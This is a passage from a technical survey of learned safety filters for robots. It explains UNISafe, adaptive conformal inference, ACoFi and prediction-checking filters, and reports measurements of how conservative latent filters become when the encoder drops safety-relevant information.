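The discount γ limits how far ahead the filter can detect a failure. Suppose ℓ is 1 in every allowed state and −1 in every failure state, and failure is inevitable in k steps. The recursion gives V = 1 − 2γ^k, which is negative only when γ^k exceeds one half. The filter can therefore detect an inevitable failure up to 4 steps ahead with γ = 0.85, 34 steps with γ = 0.98, and about 6,900 steps with γ = 0.9999.

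During operation, a separate controller, the task policy, proposes an action. The filter predicts the next latent state and looks up its value, V. If V exceeds a small threshold δ, the robot executes the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes the action of the safe policy, which is designed to maximize V.

A planner such as LS3 simulates a thousand action sequences at every decision and picks the best one for the task. The filter checks a single action one step ahead, because V already summarizes everything that can happen afterwards. It is fast because the search took place during training. Like the filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger, it works with any task policy, but it has no stored plan that has already passed a test, so nothing else protects the robot if V or the safe policy is wrong.

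### Escapes that exist only in the model

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of an incorrect V. A simulated car moves at constant speed and can only steer. It has to avoid a circle and a rectangle, but the training data contain no run that enters the rectangle. When the car is about to drive into the rectangle, the world model predicts that it will jump to a safe place elsewhere on the map. This prediction contains no failure, so V is positive even though the car is about to crash.

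The safe policy learns in the same imagined world, so it can learn to rely on such jumps. Planners exploit learned models in the same way, except that here the objective is safety instead of reward.

UNISafe treats unfamiliar transitions as failures. As in the ensemble of Chua and colleagues, five or ten small networks each predict a bell curve for the next latent state. The uncertainty u is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the pooled predictions minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is large when the networks predict narrow curves in different places, and zero when they all predict the same wide curve, because the outcome is then noisy but familiar.

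The ensemble has to evaluate the transition rather than the resulting state, because the state after an imagined jump looks ordinary. In one test, a filter that checked only for unusual latent states accepted 44% of the unsafe states, while the filter based on disagreement accepted 5%.

UNISafe then replaces the margin in the recursion with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ε is the cut-off and κ a positive constant. The new margin is negative in known failures and after any transition with u above ε. Because the recursion looks ahead, the filter intervenes before the robot reaches a state from which it cannot avoid unfamiliar territory. The detector in SODA-MPC, by comparison, raises an alarm only once the pedestrian's behaviour is already unfamiliar.

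### Where the cut-off comes from

Seo and colleagues set the cut-off ε with split conformal prediction, treating each recorded run as one case. For the block-plucking task described below, they take 100 runs that the model did not train on. For each run, they find the level that u stays below in 95% of the steps, and they set ε to the 96th smallest of these 100 levels. For a new run of the same kind, there is then at least a 95% chance that u exceeds ε in no more than 5% of the steps.

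Like the threshold in SODA-MPC, this cut-off limits false rejections of familiar transitions but not false acceptances of unfamiliar ones. The filter's interventions can also weaken the guarantee by causing a policy-induced distribution shift.

The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the cut-off. When Seo and colleagues raised it by 0.3 in the car simulation, the filter accepted 56% of the unsafe states. When they lowered it by 0.3, the filter accepted only 3% of the unsafe states but rejected 15% of the safe ones, about twice as many as at the original cut-off.

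### Experiments with UNISafe

The car simulation has only three state variables, so Seo and colleagues could calculate the true V on a grid and compare the learned filters with it. In one experiment, the training data consisted of 1,000 expert runs that stayed clear of the obstacle and 50 random runs. The ordinary latent filter, which lacks the uncertainty term, accepted 30% of the unsafe states, and UNISafe accepted 5%. From 181 difficult starting states, in which the car pointed towards the obstacle, the ordinary filter's safe policy avoided a crash 63% of the time and UNISafe's did so 82% of the time. Over all roughly 10,000 safe starting states, the rates were nearly the same, at 98% and 97%.

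The advantage depends on having little data, since both filters classified states equally well with 1,000 random runs instead of 50. UNISafe also had some help in the simulation, because the program used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty beyond the edge of the map, where states were unfamiliar but safe.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The filters receive images from two cameras. Seo and colleagues tested them with two task policies, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating 200 safe demonstrations, and repeated the tests with blocks of different size, weight and friction.

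| Task policy and blocks | Failures, no filter | Failures, ordinary filter | Failures, UNISafe | Unfinished, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement, usual | 41% | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Reinforcement, varied | 52% | 49% | 22% | 14% |
| Imitation, usual | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
| Imitation, varied | 58% | 62% | 31% | 31% |

UNISafe cut failures by roughly half or more, and the robot completed the task more often than without a filter. But the robot still failed in at least 15% of runs. With the imitating policy, the ordinary filter gave worse results than no filter. This can happen because the safe policy can also knock over the blocks.

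Separating unfamiliarity from noise mainly makes the filter less cautious. In the first setting, a version of UNISafe that measured disagreement without this separation failed in 18% of runs, slightly less often than the full version, but left 28% unfinished, compared with 8% for the full version.

In the hardware test, a robot arm played Jenga, pulling a block from a wooden tower and placing it on top. The researchers trained the world model on 720 runs, 90 of which ended in failure. They then replayed the commands from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, this time passing them through a filter. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with UNISafe. With 50 replays, the true rate for UNISafe could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. Because every replay came from a failed run, the test measures how often a filter prevents a collapse, not how often it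 would disturb good play.

### Whether the filter always guarantees safety

Seo and colleagues say in their appendix that their filter does not guarantee safety. They train it by reinforcement learning in an imperfect world model, and it depends on the robot starting in a familiar, safe state. Otherwise the safe policy may act at random or make the situation worse. Their statistical guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, and the world model can mispredict even a familiar one.

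They therefore make the robot halt and ask for human help if the proposed action fails the test and the safe policy's action has an uncertainty above ε. In the Jenga task, the robot carried on when a block had a new colour and stopped when the scene looked very different from the training images. Halting suits an arm next to a tower of blocks, but a car at full speed would need a stopping manoeuvre, and the filter would have to verify that this manoeuvre still works.

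### Adaptive conformal inference

The models in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. The next image reveals such errors, and adaptive conformal inference uses them to adjust a safety margin while the robot runs. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the method for data whose distribution changes over time and tested it on stock prices.

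At each step t, the method compares the size of the latest prediction error with a threshold q(t). If the error is larger, err(t) = 1, and otherwise err(t) = 0. The threshold is the (1 − α(t)) quantile of the past errors, and α(t) follows the rule

```
α(t+1) = α(t) + λ (α − err(t))
```

where α is the desired share of misses and λ the step size. With α = 20% and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.04, which widens the margin. A step without a miss raises it by 0.01, which narrows the margin.

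If α(t) falls below 0, the threshold becomes infinite. No miss is then possible, so α(t) rises again. If it exceeds 1, every step counts as a miss, so it falls. It therefore always stays between −λ and 1 + λ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

α(T+1) = α(1) + λ (αT − number of misses),

and since the left side is bounded, the number of misses can never stray far from αT. Gibbs and Candès conclude that

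```
| share of misses − α | ≤ ( max{ α(1), 1 − α(1) } + λ ) / (λT)
```

With the values above and α(1) = 20%, the right side is 17/T, or 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps. The result holds without any assumptions about the data, including exchangeability.

The guarantee covers only the average miss rate. Suppose the warehouse robot crosses 80 steps of open aisle, where its predictions are perfect, and then takes 20 steps around the corners of shelves, where it underestimates the danger every time. During the first 80 steps, α(t) climbs from 0.2 to 1 and the threshold falls to zero. At the corners, each miss lowers α(t) by only 0.04, and at least 80% of the recorded errors are still zero, so the threshold stays at zero. The robot has missed 20 times in 100 steps, which is the 20% it was allowed, but it missed at every step near the shelves, and any of those misses could have caused a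 collision.

A larger λ makes the method react faster but also makes the margin fluctuate more. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) derives bounds for shorter periods. Using them to draw conclusions about coverage at particular times also requires assuming that the probability of a miss changes smoothly with the threshold.

### ACoFi: adjusting the switch to the safe policy

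Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply the method to the threshold at which a latent filter switches to its safe policy. Their filter, ACoFi, has a network Q(z, a) that estimates the value of taking action a in state z. One step later, ACoFi recalculates this value from the new image, using the right-hand side of the discounted recursion. If Q was too high, the difference is the error; if Q was too low, the error counts as zero. ACoFi subtracts the current threshold q from Q to get a lower bound on the value of the next state:

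B = ( Q(z, a) − q − (1 − γ) ℓ(z) ) / γ.

If B is below a chosen minimum ε, the safe policy takes over.

Huriot and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the value of the next state falls below B (a miss) in at most a share α of steps. They call this a soft guarantee because it concerns the learned value, not actual safety. They also conclude that at least 1 − α of the steps taken by the task policy keep the value above ε. This does not follow when the safe policy acts often, because all the misses may fall on the task policy's steps. In one of their experiments with α = 20%, the task policy chose about 576 of 1,000 actions, so 200 misses would be about 35% of its steps.

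That experiment used a simulated car that drives to a series of goals among obstacles and sees them only through images. With no filter, the learned value was below zero in 287 of 1,000 steps on average. A filter with a fixed threshold reduced this to 140, and ACoFi reduced it to 36 with α = 20% and 20 with α = 10%. The car reached about 1 goal per run with any of the filters, compared with 5.9 without one.

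In a second simulation, Huriot and colleagues trained the filter on a car with constant speed and then varied its speed and steering at random. In runs of about 600 steps, the value fell below the minimum in an average of 3.4 steps with the fixed threshold and 2.4 with ACoFi. With the original dynamics, the averages were 1.2 and 0, and ACoFi used the safe policy about twice as often as the fixed threshold did.

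These counts come from the same learned value that the filters use. If V overestimates safety somewhere, a collision there is not counted as a violation, and the tables do not report actual collisions.

### Comparing predictions with what the camera shows

Cao and Bansal (2026) argue in *When World Models Lie* that the signals in UNISafe and ACoFi can both stay low while the world model is wrong. UNISafe's ensemble is trained on the same data as the world model, so its members may share the model's errors. ACoFi compares one output of the value network with another, and these outputs can agree even if the network was trained in an inaccurate world model.

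Their demonstration uses a simulated car that enters a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. In the run they plot, the ensemble's disagreement stays below its cut-off until the collision, and ACoFi's error stays at zero for several steps after the car enters the zone.

Their own filter measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the next image. This distance rises as soon as the car starts to slip. Adaptive conformal inference turns the recent distances into a radius, and the filter searches within that radius of the next predicted state for the latent state with the lowest value. If even this worst-case value is above the threshold, the filter allows the proposed action. In the slippery zone, the radius grew and the safe policy steered away in time.

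A fixed maximum size keeps the ball from growing to include states that make no sense. The filter starts with the ball at this size, so it is most cautious when it has the fewest observations. Cao and Bansal set the maximum by trajectory-level calibration, like the cut-off in UNISafe, and they prove a combined guarantee. With the settings of their hardware experiment, there is at least a 75% probability that the true latent state lies outside the ball in at most 45% of the steps in a long run. This bound is too weak to show much about safety, and Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

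In the hardware experiment, a robot arm uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a miss counts as a failure. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in each of three conditions with each of four filters, 480 runs in total. In familiar conditions, all four filters rescued a significant number of the failed throws. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and UNISafe still rescued many throws, but ACoFi and the ordinary filter rescued few. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the best of the other filters rescued half as many throws as the new one.

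In one simulation, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the researchers disturbed the world model, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled because it kept classifying the scene as unfamiliar. The new filter had somewhat more failures but the highest success rate.

The method reacts only after it detects an error, so the radius would grow too late if the slippery zone began right in front of the obstacle. The search also more than doubles the computing time, to about 40 ms per step, which is still fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second.

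### When the encoder drops the danger

All these filters work on latent states. Even the one that checks predictions against images does so by comparing latent states. If the encoder leaves an obstacle out of the latent state, the predicted state can match the observed one perfectly while the robot drives into the obstacle.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, study the consequences of such a loss. Like LS3's classifiers, a filter cannot distinguish a safe situation from an unsafe one with the same latent state. Whatever its threshold, it either accepts an action in both, which is a false acceptance in the unsafe situation, or rejects it in both, which is a false rejection in the safe one.

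Two recorded situations rarely have exactly the same latent state, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe recorded actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe action must refuse all of these safe actions, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe recorded actions it can refuse.

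They compare three ways of using safety labels:

- The world model trains without the labels, and a classifier learns them from its latent states.
- The labels also enter the training of the world model, so that its encoder has a reason to keep what matters for safety.
- The world model stays as it is, and a separate encoder trains on the safety labels alone.

Mootz and colleagues test the filters in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. One block stands in a random place and is visible only in the camera image. When a filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or the braking after it. They set each filter's threshold by split conformal prediction, so that the filter should accept 2% of unsafe actions.

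| | Classifier on the world model | Labels in the world model's training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Same, if the block is the cause | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs that end at a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Runs that end at the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

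All three filters meet the 2% target, but the first accepts 15% of the actions that are unsafe because of the block. It still meets the target because its error rate is lower at the walls, whose positions never change. A test with 600 pairs of scenes confirms that the first filter misses unsafe actions near the block because its decisions do not depend on the block's position. The two scenes in each pair differ only in where the block stands, and the same action is unsafe in one and safe in the other. The first filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The filter with the separate encoder distinguished the two scenes in 86% of pairs.

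The loss has a larger effect at stricter thresholds. When the permitted share of accepted unsafe actions falls from 20% to 0.2%, the share of safe actions that the first filter rejects rises from 4% to 67%. With the separate encoder, it rises from 4% to 28%.

Adding the labels to the world model's training hardly helped, perhaps because the encoder still had to help predict the next latent state. A separate encoder avoids this conflict, but it can recover only what the camera shows.

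The overlap also depends on cell size. With twice as many cells, it falls to about 85% for the first design and 37% for the third. A trained classifier can make finer distinctions than one decision per cell, so the first filter refuses 30% of safe actions rather than 96%. Refusals also have causes other than missing information. The same small classifier refused 26% of safe actions when it received the exact positions of the ball and the block, which is more than it refused with the separate encoder.

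With no filter, the planner reached 72% of the goals, and 48% of its runs ended in a contact. With the separate-encoder filter, it still reached 72% of the goals, and contacts fell to about 7%. The other two filters had fewer contacts, but they stopped the ball before it reached most of the goals. None of these contact rates can be predicted from the 2% limit, because it applies to single actions and Mootz and colleagues calibrated it on random pushes, not on the planner's.
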